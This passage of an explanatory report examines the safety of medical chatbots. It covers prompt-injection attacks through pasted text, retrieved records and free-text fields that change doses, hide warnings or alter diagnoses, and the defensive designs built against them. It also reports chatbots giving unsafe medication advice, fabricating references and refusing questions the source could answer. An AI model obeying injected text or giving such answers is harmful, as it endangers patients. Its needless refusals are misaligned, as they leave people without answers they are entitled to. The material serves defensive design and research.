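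When a passage named only a broader family of diseases, the models declined to answer less often than when the passage named nothing relevant, and they often picked a related but wrong disease. A leaflet chatbot could similarly present a warning about "heart problems" as a warning about one particular heart condition.

The three models date from 2024 and have 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the labels were written for professionals. Larger models may handle gaps in the text better. In the benchmark by Xiong and colleagues, who worked with FDA reviewers, the leading commercial models declined about 99% of the 3,935 questions that the label did not answer, but they also refused questions that it did answer. On a score that penalises both errors, the smallest model, Llama-8B, did best with 0.80, and GPT-5.2 did worst with 0.70.

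A needless refusal sends a patient to the pharmacist with a question the leaflet could have answered. If this happens often, the patient will probably stop using the chatbot or switch to one that answers everything. The researchers checked only that a particular term was missing from the label, which could still have contained the answer in other words. The benchmark may therefore overstate, or occasionally understate, how well the models decline when they should.

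### Warnings in another part of the text

A chatbot may also report that a leaflet has no warning because it looked in the wrong section. Rayeed and colleagues searched US drug labels for 1,416 contraindications listed in a medical database, each pairing a drug with a condition. The condition appeared in the "Contraindications" section in 2.61% of cases and anywhere in the label in 22.88%. Most of the safety information was in the warnings and in the section on specific groups of patients.

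The database often lists a narrow subtype where the label gives the general disease, and many of its "contraindications" are reasons for caution rather than a ban, so these figures do not show that labels leave out three-quarters of the known dangers. But a developer who gives the model only the contraindications section will leave out most of the warnings. The equivalent mistake with a European leaflet would be to use the "Do not take" list in section 2 and skip the precautions that follow it.

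Giving the model the whole text creates another difficulty. In the test by Xiong and colleagues, models did much better when they received only the passages that contained the answer:

| GPT-5.2's accuracy | Whole label | Only the relevant passages |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in one section | 54.1% | 81.7% |
| Answer combines two sections | 41.7% | 80.6% |

Some of the difference may come from the marking. Another model marked each answer by comparing it with a reference answer based on one or two sections of the label, so it may have marked down answers that correctly drew on other sections.

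Retrieval can narrow the text down first, but it may miss the relevant passages. For questions about one section, the top result of a keyword search contained 56% of the needed passages on average, compared with 42% for a search by similarity of meaning. Keyword search would probably do worse with real patients, because a language model wrote the test questions from the labels and reused much of their vocabulary. A patient might ask about "feeling sick", which shares no keyword with a passage that only mentions "nausea".

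A chatbot that only quotes its source can still omit something important. *Clean & Clear* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2025) describes one that answers from hospital guidelines by selecting lines from them. In automatic tests it found every relevant line, though on average more than half of the lines it returned were irrelevant. But doctors who rated its answers to set questions found a major omission in one of 39 ratings. The results may differ because the automatic tests ran each request five times and the doctors' test ran it only once.

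### Doctors and AMIE with the drug information available

*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors with AMIE, a medical research system from Google. The test, RxQA, has 600 multiple-choice questions based on US drug labels and the British National Formulary, a reference work for prescribers. Pharmacists revised the questions and rated their difficulty.

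Primary care doctors answered from memory and then with the relevant drug information in front of them. AMIE also answered with and without drug information, but it had to find the information itself. Guessing would score 25%.

| Questions | AMIE from memory | AMIE with drug information | Doctors from memory | Doctors with drug information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier (282) | 52.8% | 73.8% | 46.5% | 67.4% |
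| Harder (318) | 50.6% | 57.9% | 41.5% | 47.8% |

AMIE's lead over the doctors was statistically significant only on the harder questions. The drug information raised both AMIE's and the doctors' scores by about 21 percentage points on the easier questions but by only 6 or 7 on the harder ones. Even with the right text, the doctors got more than half of the harder questions wrong. A chatbot that shows patients the correct passage may therefore still leave them to do the difficult part, working out what it means for them.

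The researchers probably exaggerated how much the text helped AMIE by keeping only questions that Google's Gemini, which AMIE also runs on, needed the drug information to answer correctly. Multiple choice also tests little beyond whether the text supports the answer, since picking the right option doesn't require adding a warning or stating how common a side effect is.

These figures come from the March 2025 preprint, which used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model. *Nature* published the paper in June 2026, according to Nature Asia (2026), so the publication date makes the result look more recent than it is.

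### Leaflets and prescriptions in Brazil

Patients need instructions they can follow as well as correct facts. In *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, Reis, Albergaria and colleagues (2026) asked 62 Brazilian health professionals, including doctors, nurses and dentists, to write prescriptions for simulated patients. A model then wrote instructions for the patient, and the professional judged them without knowing which model had written them.

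The study compared ChatGPT-4.0, Llama 3.1-8B, and the same Llama model with passages retrieved from official Brazilian leaflets. Each received 66 ratings. The table shows how many of them reported each kind of error:

| Error | ChatGPT-4.0 | Llama without leaflets | Llama with leaflets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could lead to incorrect use of the medicine | 15 (22.7%) | 19 (28.8%) | 19 (28.8%) |
| Contradictory or vague | 4 (6.1%) | 23 (34.8%) | 11 (16.7%) |
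| Factual but not medical | 1 (1.5%) | 10 (15.2%) | 5 (7.6%) |
| Unrelated or meaningless | 7 (10.6%) | 9 (13.6%) | 6 (9.1%) |

The published table gives 22.8% for both Llama results in the top row, but 19 of 66 is 28.8%.

With the leaflets, half as many instructions were vague or contradictory, and the professionals also rated the instructions as more complete. Factual errors also halved, but there were few enough that this could be chance. The most dangerous errors in the table, instructions that could lead a patient to use the medicine incorrectly, did not become rarer.

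One possible reason is that a leaflet describes the usual ways to take a medicine, while a prescription sets a dose for one patient, so an instruction can match the leaflet and still contradict what the doctor prescribed. The study did not test this explanation. The same problem arises when a patient asks a leaflet chatbot how many tablets to take, because the leaflet does not contain the dose her doctor prescribed.

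An earlier Brazilian test of Llama 3 on 119 simulated prescriptions was more encouraging. Instructions written with the help of leaflets contained fewer critical errors, according to a literature review by Abedi, Chu and Khan (2026), *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Evidence-Informed Guidance on Cannabidiol Use*.

The newer study could have missed a similar improvement. It had only 66 ratings for each version of Llama. If those ratings are treated as independent, the result is compatible with leaflets having lowered or raised the rate of dangerous instructions by about 15 percentage points. The professionals also disagreed widely about some of the texts. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, and a newer model might make better use of the same leaflets.

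## Designs that limit what untrusted text can do

Training makes a model less likely to follow an injected instruction but cannot rule it out. A developer can still control what happens to the model's output. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues build all their designs on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, the surrounding software must make it impossible for that text to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings.

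The leaflet chatbot can only write answers, and the diagnosis chatbot can only search a database, consult a doctor and write. Their answers can still injure someone, so giving advice is itself a consequential action. The principle is harder to apply here than to an assistant that manages files. Software can prevent a file assistant from deleting anything after it has read a stranger's document, but a patient's question has to affect the chatbot's answer. The designs for medical chatbots therefore restrict how the question can affect the answer.

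### Why training and filters are not enough

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also says that detectors, training and data markers are weak defences because models cannot separate instructions from data. The Record reports that the agency expects injection to remain a risk that developers have to manage through careful design and operation.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, points out that good benchmark results cannot show that no attack will succeed, and cites work in which attackers who adapted to their target got past twelve recent defences. Ordinary software, by contrast, can enforce a rule whatever the model does. If it can only display sentences copied from the leaflet, it will never display an invented guideline.

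Much harm still got past simple filters in tests on the MPIB benchmark. Lee, Jang and Choi used a small model to remove hostile instructions from users' messages before the messages reached each of 13 models. The rate of serious harm under direct attack fell for all 13, by between 3 and 18 percentage points, but the lowest rate was still 50.7%. Telling the models more firmly to put the developer's instructions first sometimes increased the rate, which rose from 76.1% to 86.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. A combination of filters also raised the share of harmless questions that the medical model Meditron-70B refused, from 16.0% to 33.6%. The benchmark's main judge may be too severe, and the researchers describe these filters as diagnostic tools, not finished products, so a commercial filter could do better.

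Restrictions can also make a system less useful. Dongol notes that a rule blocking every action would count as secure, so developers have to check separately that the system still does its job. For a leaflet chatbot, that means checking that it still answers questions.

### Citing the leaflet

The simplest design for the leaflet chatbot makes the model cite the passage behind each statement. Patients can check the answer against those passages, and the chatbot can still answer their exact question. But the model writes the answer freely, so injected text can change it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that citations do not guarantee a correct answer even without an attack.

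Software can easily check whether a cited passage appears in the leaflet, but it can't easily check whether the passage supports the answer. Suppose the chatbot tells a patient that she may take ibuprofen with her medicine and cites the leaflet's paragraph on other medicines, which warns against that combination. The cited paragraph is genuine, and only a patient who reads it will notice that it contradicts the answer. Many won't read it, because people tend to ignore extra information once checking it becomes tedious.

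### Showing only the leaflet's own words

A stricter design uses the model only to find the relevant passages in the leaflet. The model could return passage numbers, for example, and ordinary software would copy those passages onto the screen. An injection then cannot add a false dose or recommend a competitor's product, because every word the patient reads about her medicine comes from the leaflet. Software has to do the copying because a model that retyped the passages could alter a number.

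This design doesn't give patients a direct answer. Someone who asks whether she will feel nauseous gets the leaflet's list of side effects and has to find nausea in it. The list gives the frequency stated in the leaflet, which a model might have distorted, but the design also repeats any mistake in the leaflet.

### Summarising without the question

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a friendlier version, in which a model summarises the selected passages without seeing the question. Let *g* be the step that selects passages and *h* the step that summarises them:

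*S* = *g*(question, leaflet)

answer = *h*(*S*)

The question appears only in the first line. If two questions lead to the same selection *S*, the summarising model receives the same text for both, so nothing else in the questions can affect the answer. For example, if one patient asks about a missed dose and another asks the same thing with a page of injected text underneath, the injected text has no effect if the model selects the same passages for both.

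An attacker's injected text may therefore determine which passages the patient gets, but it cannot add a sentence to them. If a leaflet has 30 passages and the software uses at most three, in leaflet order, there are 4,526 possible selections, including the empty one.

This works only if the developer removes the question and the earlier messages in the conversation before the summary is written. The selecting model also has to return passage numbers instead of text, because otherwise it could copy part of the injection into *S*.

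The summarising model can still make ordinary mistakes, such as turning "uncommon" into "rare". But because the model never sees the question, a developer could run it on each passage in advance and have a pharmacist correct the short summaries. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues do not suggest this, although it follows from their design. MediScan also generated its answers in advance, but no pharmacist checked them.

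With this design, the chatbot cannot discuss a patient's own situation. If a patient remembers at bedtime that she missed her morning dose, the chatbot gives her the general rule for missed doses, and she has to apply it herself.

### Warnings that the question can hide

In all of these designs, the patient's question still affects which parts of the leaflet she sees, so hidden text that she pastes in can keep the contraindications out of the answer. Every sentence she reads may be faithful to the leaflet, and she will have no sign that a warning is missing. A poor search can also leave out warnings without any attack, as with the patient who asks only about crushing a tablet.

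The software could prevent this by showing the warning sections every time, whatever the model selects. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues do not propose this, so it is an inference from their design and not a tested remedy. If *W* is the text of the warnings, then

answer = *W* + *h*(*S*).

The developer fixes the warnings, *W*, when loading the leaflet, and the software copies them to the screen without passing them through a model. No question can remove them, because *W* does not depend on the question.

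The leaflet's section 2 is long, and patients who see all of it under every answer will soon stop reading it. Showing only the "Do not take" list would omit the precautions. As a compromise, the chatbot could show the full warnings when a patient first names a medicine, then a short reminder with a link under each later answer. Only a trial with patients could establish whether they read the warnings or the reminders.

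### Removing the patient's words from the diagnosis

The diagnosis chatbot is harder to protect because the patient's account has to reach the database or the doctor. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose removing some of the text from the context before the model writes the final answer:

| Design | Text left in the context for the final answer |
|---|---|
| No protection | Patient's message, symptom summary, diagnosis |
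| Message removed | Symptom summary, diagnosis |
| Message and summary removed | Diagnosis |

Once the message is removed, an injected instruction can affect the final answer only through the summary. A model that follows the instruction may still write whatever the attacker wants there. If the case goes to a doctor, the doctor reads the summary and would probably notice an obviously malicious sentence, but attackers can use characters that a computer reads and a screen does not display. If the database supplies the diagnosis, nobody reads the summary.

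This design also loses everything the summary leaves out. Suppose a patient describes a rash and asks whether she could infect her grandmother. If the summary lists only the rash, the model will explain the diagnosis without receiving her question.

Removing the summary as well leaves only the diagnosis, which comes from a source the designers trust. Injected text can no longer change how the model words that diagnosis, but it can still change the diagnosis itself, because the doctor or the database works from the summary. If an injected instruction makes the model write "mild headache" in the summary, the patient will get an accurate explanation of a diagnosis for a mild headache. The answer also cannot respond to anything the patient said. A patient who wrote in Portuguese might get a reply in English, unless the software recorded her language separately.

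### A fixed symptom form

The strictest of the diagnosis designs restricts the summary to a form with fixed fields and permitted values, which the model fills in instead of writing sentences. This technique is known as structured output. Software can enforce the format while the model writes by setting the probability of every token that would break the format to zero at each step.

Suppose the form has 20 yes/no fields. The number of possible summaries is

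2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

An attacker might produce any of these, but none contains free text, so none can carry an instruction to the model that writes the final answer. Adding a free-text box for "other symptoms" would remove this protection, even if the software checked that every field was in the right place.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea outside medicine in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. In their design, a model that has read untrusted text may pass on only numbers, yes/no values and choices from a fixed list. They also limit the length of lists, since an attacker could encode a message in a long series of numbers. In their tests of assistants for shopping, scheduling and fixing software bugs, the design reduced the attack success rate to zero.

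However, a form does not stop false information, which Jacob and colleagues exclude from their definition of an attack. If injected text makes the model tick "no" for a stiff neck, the form is still valid and the doctor has no reason to doubt it. The patient may also be wrong about a symptom. Dongol describes the same limit in systems that isolate the model that reads untrusted text, where an injection can no longer issue commands but can still corrupt the model's answer.

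A yes/no form can record false information when a patient leaves something out. If the student with the sudden headache does not say how it began, the model must still tick "yes" or "no" for sudden onset. If it ticks "no", the doctor will think the headache came on gradually. A third option, "not known", avoids this. Twenty fields with three options each allow about 3.5 billion different summaries, still without any free text. The software can also ask the patient about every field marked "not known" before it searches the database. Such gaps are much harder to detect in a free-text summary.

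Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect the chatbot to keep most of its usefulness with the form if a rigid format can describe the symptoms. Many symptoms fit such a format easily, but the order in which they appeared, or a strange sensation that the patient struggles to describe, may not. The doctor never receives information that the form has no field for.

The patient could check the completed form before the search, since 20 short answers are easier to check than a paragraph, and the doctor could check the final wording. Dongol compares two rules for an assistant that needs its user's approval before it sends a message. If the user approves only the act of sending, injected text can make the assistant send a different message. If she approves the exact message, the assistant can send only that. By analogy, the doctor should approve the words the patient will read as well as the diagnosis,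 although this takes more of the doctor's time.

### A defence that checks medical claims

In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) tested a defence for systems in which several models discuss a case before answering. They added a passage arguing for a wrong answer to the patient's record in each of 591 multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams. Two of their eight attacks gave the models an instruction, and the other six used persuasion, such as a note claiming that specialists had agreed on the wrong treatment.

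Discussion did not reliably protect the systems, because every model read the same injected passage. But the models could often recognise the passage as unsupported when they judged it separately. In cases where a system had followed the passage, the researchers asked the same model to compare it with the patient's findings, and the model rejected it 84% to 89% of the time. The defence uses this ability:

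1. A small model sorts the sentences of the record into findings, such as symptoms and test results, and judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations.
2. A larger model checks whether any of the judgements support the system's answer. If none do, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, the larger model compares each judgement with the findings, and the software deletes the unsupported ones.
4. If the software deleted anything, the system answers again from the text that remains.

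The table shows the share of correctly answered questions for which the attack changed the system's answer to the one the attacker chose. PromptArmor, the strongest of the earlier defences, looks for injected text and removes it.

| System | No defence | PromptArmor | New defence | Accuracy without an attack, before and after adding the new defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, Qwen | 28.7% | 14.3% | 4.1% | 90.9%, 90.5% |
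| MDAgents, Qwen | 26.8% | 15.0% | 3.7% | 89.3%, 89.0% |
| MedAgents, Qwen | 21.7% | 9.9% | 4.2% | 90.4%, 90.0% |
| Single model, Llama | 52.2% | 17.7% | 5.6% | 83.2%, 82.9% |
| MDAgents, Llama | 60.9% | 23.9% | 7.4% | 81.4%, 81.2% |

The defence lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points and cost about $2 per 1,000 records. It also worked on false statements that contain no instruction, which filters tend to miss. PromptArmor, for example, flagged none of the texts from MPIB or from MedMisBench, a benchmark of misleading medical statements. On MPIB's harmful documents, the defence reduced the share of answers that were misleading or worse from 26.5% to 14.1% for MDAgents with Qwen.

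But the defence also deletes true information that the checking model cannot confirm. On the hardest set of questions, adding a truthful note to the record raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, and the defence cut it to 52%. The defence is most likely to remove outside information when the model cannot answer correctly without it, which is when that information is most useful.

The defence relies on a model's judgement, so it gives no guarantee. In a test on 100 questions, attackers who could rewrite their text up to five times after seeing the answer succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases, compared with 54% to 84% without the defence. Sakib and colleagues also assume the patient's findings are correct, so the defence would not detect a false laboratory value or a patient who wrongly says she has no allergies. Exam questions are shorter and tidier than real medical records.

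### A redesigned hospital report system

Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, tested software that writes hospital reports from invented patient records. Some of the reports include a Covid-19 diagnosis. In the original version, one model had access to all the data and tools. The redesign divided the work among four agents, gave each only the data and tools it needed, and blocked it from using any tool not on its list. It also screened for known injection phrases in requests. Kearns ran 20 attacks through retrieved records and 20 through free-text fields, on five small commercial models.

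| Goal and route of the attack | Successes, original | Successes, redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Any goal, through retrieved records | 31 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Any goal, through free-text fields | 42 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| Misuse a tool or replace the report, both routes | 17 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Disclose data or hidden instructions, both routes | 9 of 70 | 3 of 70 |
| Change the diagnosis, through retrieved records | 24 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
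| Change the diagnosis, through free-text fields | 23 of 30 | 22 of 30 |

The redesign was also more accurate without an attack, with 86.5% of its reports correct, compared with 72.5% of the original's. It was slower, with the median report taking between 5 and 72 seconds longer depending on the model and the type of report. The cost per report usually rose by no more than 20%, but one model's Covid-19 reports cost 51% more.

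The redesign stopped nearly all the attacks that needed data or tools outside an agent's task. But an agent that writes reports can write a false diagnosis without extra data or tools, and 32 of the 35 attacks that still worked made an agent do this. Two of them imitated a doctor's note and succeeded against every model in both versions. The screening rejected only two of the 20 attacks in free-text fields, both of which used generic wording.

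The redesign protected the diagnosis much better against retrieved records than against free-text fields. Kearns suggests this is because the report-writing agent received retrieved text only as another agent's structured output but received free text directly. This explanation would support using a fixed symptom form, but it is unconfirmed because Kearns did not record how each agent handled the text.

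The study compared a complete redesign with an insecure original, so it cannot show which change helped most. Kearns ran each attack once per model, was the only person to score the results, and sorted the attacks by goal only after seeing the results.

Kearns recommends that software copy clinical values straight from the diagnostic tool into the report after the model writes it, so that injected text cannot alter them. The study did not test this. The diagnosis chatbot could similarly show the doctor's own words next to the model's explanation.

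### The designs compared

The entries for the leaflet and diagnosis designs follow from how the designs work, and those in the last two rows come from the 2026 tests.

| Design | Injected instructions | False information | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and filters | Fewer succeed, with no guarantee | Filters for instructions often miss it | No protection |
| Citing passages | Can still change the answer | The patient may notice if she reads the passage | No protection |
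| Showing selected passages | Cannot add text, but can hide passages | Keeps out text from other sources, but repeats the leaflet's mistakes | Warnings may be missing |
| Summarising without the question | Can affect only the choice of passages | As above, and the summary may add mistakes | Warnings may be missing, and the summary may drop details |
| Always showing the warnings (an inference) | Cannot hide the warnings | Repeats the leaflet's mistakes | Shows every warning in the sections chosen, if the patient reads them |
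| Removing the patient's message | Can reach the answer through the summary | Passes through the summary | The answer ignores whatever the summary left out |
| Removing the message and the summary | Cannot change the wording directly, but can change the diagnosis | Can change the diagnosis | The answer cannot respond to the patient's own words |
| Fixed symptom form | Cannot pass on a command, but can cause wrong entries | Passes through as wrong entries | A "not known" option reveals gaps, but symptoms without a field are lost |
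| Checking claims against findings | 4% to 7% succeed on exam questions, and about 30% when the attacker adapts | Removes many false judgements but accepts false findings | Can delete true information |
| Agents with limited data and tools | Stops most misuse of data and tools, but not false diagnoses | Not tested separately | Not tested separately |

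## How the risks differ from those of general-purpose assistants

Most research on prompt injection concerns assistants that use tools, which are functions of other software that the model can call, for tasks such as managing email, booking hotels or changing computer code. The leaflet and diagnosis chatbots do little besides write. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also analyse an email and calendar assistant, which makes a useful contrast.

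| | Email and calendar assistant | Leaflet or diagnosis chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| How harm usually occurs | The software does something the user did not want, such as forwarding a private message | The patient acts on a wrong or incomplete answer |
| Who is attacked | The user, by an outsider | The company, by a user, or the patient, by an outsider whose text reaches the chatbot |
| How correct an answer must be | A rough summary is often good enough | One wrong number or missing warning can injure someone |
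| Whether the user can check it | Usually, because she knows what she asked for | Often not, because she asked about something she did not know |
| How far the developer can restrict the task | Only a little, because requests vary so much | A great deal, because most questions are of a few kinds |

An email assistant has the same access to the account as its user, so she would gain nothing by attacking it. But an outsider who sends her an email with hidden instructions might get the assistant to leak company secrets, tell a colleague in her name to ignore a security alert, or move an urgent message to a folder she never opens.

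### Why words alone can harm

The case for treating medical chatbots differently rests on four premises:

1. Blocking a tool prevents only the harm that the software would do with that tool.
2. An email or coding assistant does most of the harm its designers fear by using tools, for example by sending private data to an attacker.
3. A medical chatbot can injure a patient through its answer alone, because she may take the wrong dose or stay at home when she needs an ambulance.
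4. She can do either of these without the chatbot using any tool.

If they are all true, blocking tools protects the user of an email assistant far more than it protects a patient.

Injected text can also do harm through false information in a general-purpose assistant, even when it can't change which actions the assistant takes. Suppose a user asks her assistant to email today's schedule to her boss. In one design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, the assistant commits to its plan before it opens the calendar. It will read today's entries, then write one email to the boss. Hidden text in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says. The boss may then miss a meeting because of a false sentence, much as a patient may miss a dose because of one in a chatbot's answer.

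The third premise depends on patients following the advice. The risk from a wrong answer is

P(harm) = P(wrong answer) × P(acts on it | wrong answer) × P(injury | acts on it).

Patients can judge a chatbot's answer before acting on it, a safeguard that an email user lacks when her assistant sends something without asking. But this only helps if patients are more suspicious of wrong answers than of right ones, and participants in the Oxford trial could barely tell the models' correct suggestions from the wrong ones.

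Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include harmful replies among the outputs that a secure system should prevent. However, their minimum requirement covers only tool use, so the leaflet chatbot meets it even without any measures to protect the patient.

### Two questions about a dose

A patient might ask the leaflet chatbot how many tablets she can take in a day, and text she has pasted in might make it answer eight when the leaflet's limit is four. The developer cannot prevent this by disabling a tool, because the chatbot uses none. Any protection has to come from controlling what the answer says, for example by having software copy the dose from the leaflet.

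Suppose someone asks a general-purpose assistant about the dose of a medicine, and the assistant is connected to their email, their calendar and a program that runs code. Disconnecting these tools would stop it from leaking their messages but would not change its answer about the dose. Disconnecting its web search might make the answer worse, because the model would have to rely on what it learned in training. Removing tools therefore does not prevent false answers about medicines, whether the assistant is general-purpose or built for medical use.

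In a lawsuit against OpenAI, David Rosenthal of Washington state alleges harm of this kind. He had taken 30 mg of the stimulant Adderall and asked ChatGPT whether he could add hydroxyzine, an antihistamine. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, he alleges that it told him there were "no dangerous interactions" and that he could take 25 mg. He also alleges that it offered to help him come off a mood stabiliser his doctor had recently prescribed. He spent several weeks in hospital in 2025.

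These are allegations, and the complaint acknowledges that ChatGPT sometimes urged him to follow his doctor's orders. Rosenthal's account does not involve an attacker or a misused tool. OpenAI did not respond to the broadcaster's request for comment. The company is also accused of practising medicine without a licence in a separate case, reported in CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

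### Who can catch the mistake

Developers can require the user's approval before an email assistant sends anything. This works reasonably well because the user knows whom she wanted to write to and roughly what she wanted to say. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded users may approve unsafe actions, and that even a careful user can miss hidden data.

Asking users for approval is a much less useful safeguard for medical advice. A chatbot could ask a patient to confirm that she wants to take eight tablets, but she can't judge whether that is safe if she asked because she didn't know the limit. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, point out that patients may recognise a dangerous answer only after they have followed it and been harmed. A doctor using a chatbot may catch the mistake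 before acting on it.

Mistakes in medical advice are also harder to discover. An unwanted email sent by a general-purpose assistant remains in the sent folder, and somebody has received it. But Draelos and colleagues note that if a patient becomes seriously ill after following bad advice, nobody is likely to search her chat history for the cause. Researchers at Binghamton University, quoted by CBS News, say that users have no channel for reporting such harm and that no record of it exists outside the platform.

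A leaflet chatbot's answers are easier to check than a general-purpose assistant's because the leaflet is short and the patient usually has a copy in the medicine box. If the chatbot names the section it used, she can quickly compare its answer with the text. A general-purpose assistant may combine several web pages with what it learned in training, so she would have to work out where each statement came from.

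### What a narrow task makes possible

Medical answers must meet a stricter standard, but a developer can also restrict a narrow chatbot in ways that would make a general one far less useful. A leaflet chatbot can use a single approved source, a diagnosis chatbot can use a fixed symptom form, and both can refuse every other kind of question. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that developers can secure agents built for one application against injection, but cannot yet do so for general-purpose agents.

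In their example, a furniture shop's customer service chatbot can refuse questions in two ways. In the first, a separate program classifies each message as a whole as either about furniture or not, so a user can get an unrelated request through by attaching it to a question about a sofa. In the second, the developer lists acceptable requests, and the software rejects any message that does not closely resemble one of them.

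The list of approved questions would suit a leaflet chatbot well, since most of the questions it receives are predictable. An attacker could still word a message to resemble an approved question, but would gain little if the software discarded the message and answered the approved question instead. However, the chatbot would reject reasonable questions the developer had not thought of.

A general-purpose assistant cannot work from such a list, because the same person may want a recipe, a letter to her landlord and help with a spreadsheet. It could refuse only medical questions, and Rosenthal's complaint argues that a reasonable product would have declined to answer his and referred him to a professional. However, health also comes up in other tasks. If someone asks for a recipe and mentions a food allergy, an assistant that refused to consider the allergy would be more dangerous than one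 that took it into account.

The leaflet chatbot has to meet a stricter standard than the email assistant, but its developer has more ways to meet it, such as restricting which questions it answers. Those restrictions protect patients only while they use it. If the chatbot refuses a question, the patient can ask a general-purpose assistant the same thing a few seconds later.

### How many people ask general-purpose assistants

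OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), published on 23 July, reports that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial published in March, gives an earlier OpenAI figure of 230 million. Both counts are OpenAI's own and include people who want help with an exercise routine as well as people who are ill.

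OpenAI estimates that users in the United States sent over 40 million messages a week about another person's healthcare between 9 and 29 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities*. A carer may know even less about the patient's other illnesses and medicines than the patient does.

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from the year to June 2026, shared by volunteers in the United States. About one in ten was mainly about health and medicine, the most common subject. The share peaked at about one in eight around 5 and 6 in the morning, when most surgeries and pharmacies are closed. Because the volunteers chose to take part, they may not be typical of all users.

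Rare mistakes matter at this scale. No one knows how often people receive dangerous answers and follow them, but if 1 in 10,000 of those 300 million people did, that would be 30,000 people every week.

### Health products built on general models

Researchers ran the triage test described earlier on the separate space in ChatGPT where OpenAI first put its health features. Even among people with access to that space, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside it, so the test did not cover the part of ChatGPT where most of these conversations happened.

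OpenAI lets ChatGPT use connected medical records in any conversation, with the user's permission. Free users get GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users get GPT-5.6 Sol, the same models that write letters and code, although OpenAI also trains them specifically for health conversations. The company asks users to check important details, because a record may still list a medicine that the patient has stopped taking.

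This product carries both kinds of risk. A wrong answer about a medicine can injure the patient, and an unwanted action can disclose her records, because ChatGPT can send messages through other connected services. OpenAI has added checks that such sharing matches the user's request, and ChatGPT may ask her to confirm some sensitive actions. These privacy safeguards don't prevent medical errors such as a wrong dose.

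Products for hospitals are gaining tools too. OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agents that operate other healthcare software. An instruction injected into a patient's record could then cause an agent to take a wrong action as well as write a wrong sentence, depending on what the hospital allows it to do. There is also a dispute over what Doctronic's medical chatbot, which is part of a pilot in Utah, could do beyond writing.

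### An audit of five general-purpose chatbots

In February 2025, a team led by a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested the general-purpose chatbots Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. It published the audit in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. Each chatbot answered ten questions on each of five subjects: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance.

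Two experts rated each of the 250 answers. They called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead a member of the public to ineffective treatment, or to harm if followed without professional guidance. Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026) reports that 49.6% of the answers were problematic (30% somewhat and 19.6% highly).

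The researchers chose subjects that attract a lot of misinformation and wrote questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or unsafe advice. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports the researchers' caution that these questions may have exaggerated the problem. The Straits Times' *AI chatbots are pretty bad at dishing out health advice*, by the medical data scientist Carsten Eickhoff, adds that the team used the free versions available at the time, and that paid or newer ones may do better.

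Half of the questions were open-ended and usually asked for a list. The other half were closed, with a fixed set of possible answers. The published figures imply these counts:

| Rating | Open-ended questions | Closed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Not problematic | 51 (41%) | 75 (60%) |
| Somewhat problematic | 34 (27%) | 41 (33%) |
| Highly problematic | 40 (32%) | 9 (7%) |

The difference between the answers to open and closed questions supports restricting what a medical chatbot may answer, although the questions differed in content as well as form. Patients naturally ask open questions, so the developer would have to restrict the answers. The chatbots refused only two of the 250 questions. Both refusals came from Meta AI, on anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments. A leaflet chatbot that kept to its task would have refused most of the 250.

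Reports of the audit differ on Grok's results. BMJ Group says 58% of Grok's answers were highly problematic, while Eickhoff says 58% were problematic to any degree. Eickhoff's version is more likely. If both were right, Grok would have given 29 highly problematic answers and no somewhat problematic ones, while the other four chatbots together gave only 20 highly problematic answers.

The chatbots' references were a poor means of checking their answers. When the researchers asked for ten scientific references, the median list was only 40% complete, and none of the 25 lists was fully accurate. Some of the papers did not exist. Newer models have the same fault. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that between 18.2% and 50.0% of ChatGPT-5.2's references on rosacea were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific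 references for 70% of the questions, which avoids false reassurance.

Tests with ordinary questions give a better idea of what most patients receive. In late 2024, Draelos and colleagues asked four chatbots 222 questions that people commonly type into search engines, such as how to treat a baby with a high fever. Doctors rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. The share they judged problematic ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama. They rated 5% of Claude's answers as unsafe, and 13% each of GPT-4o's and Llama's.

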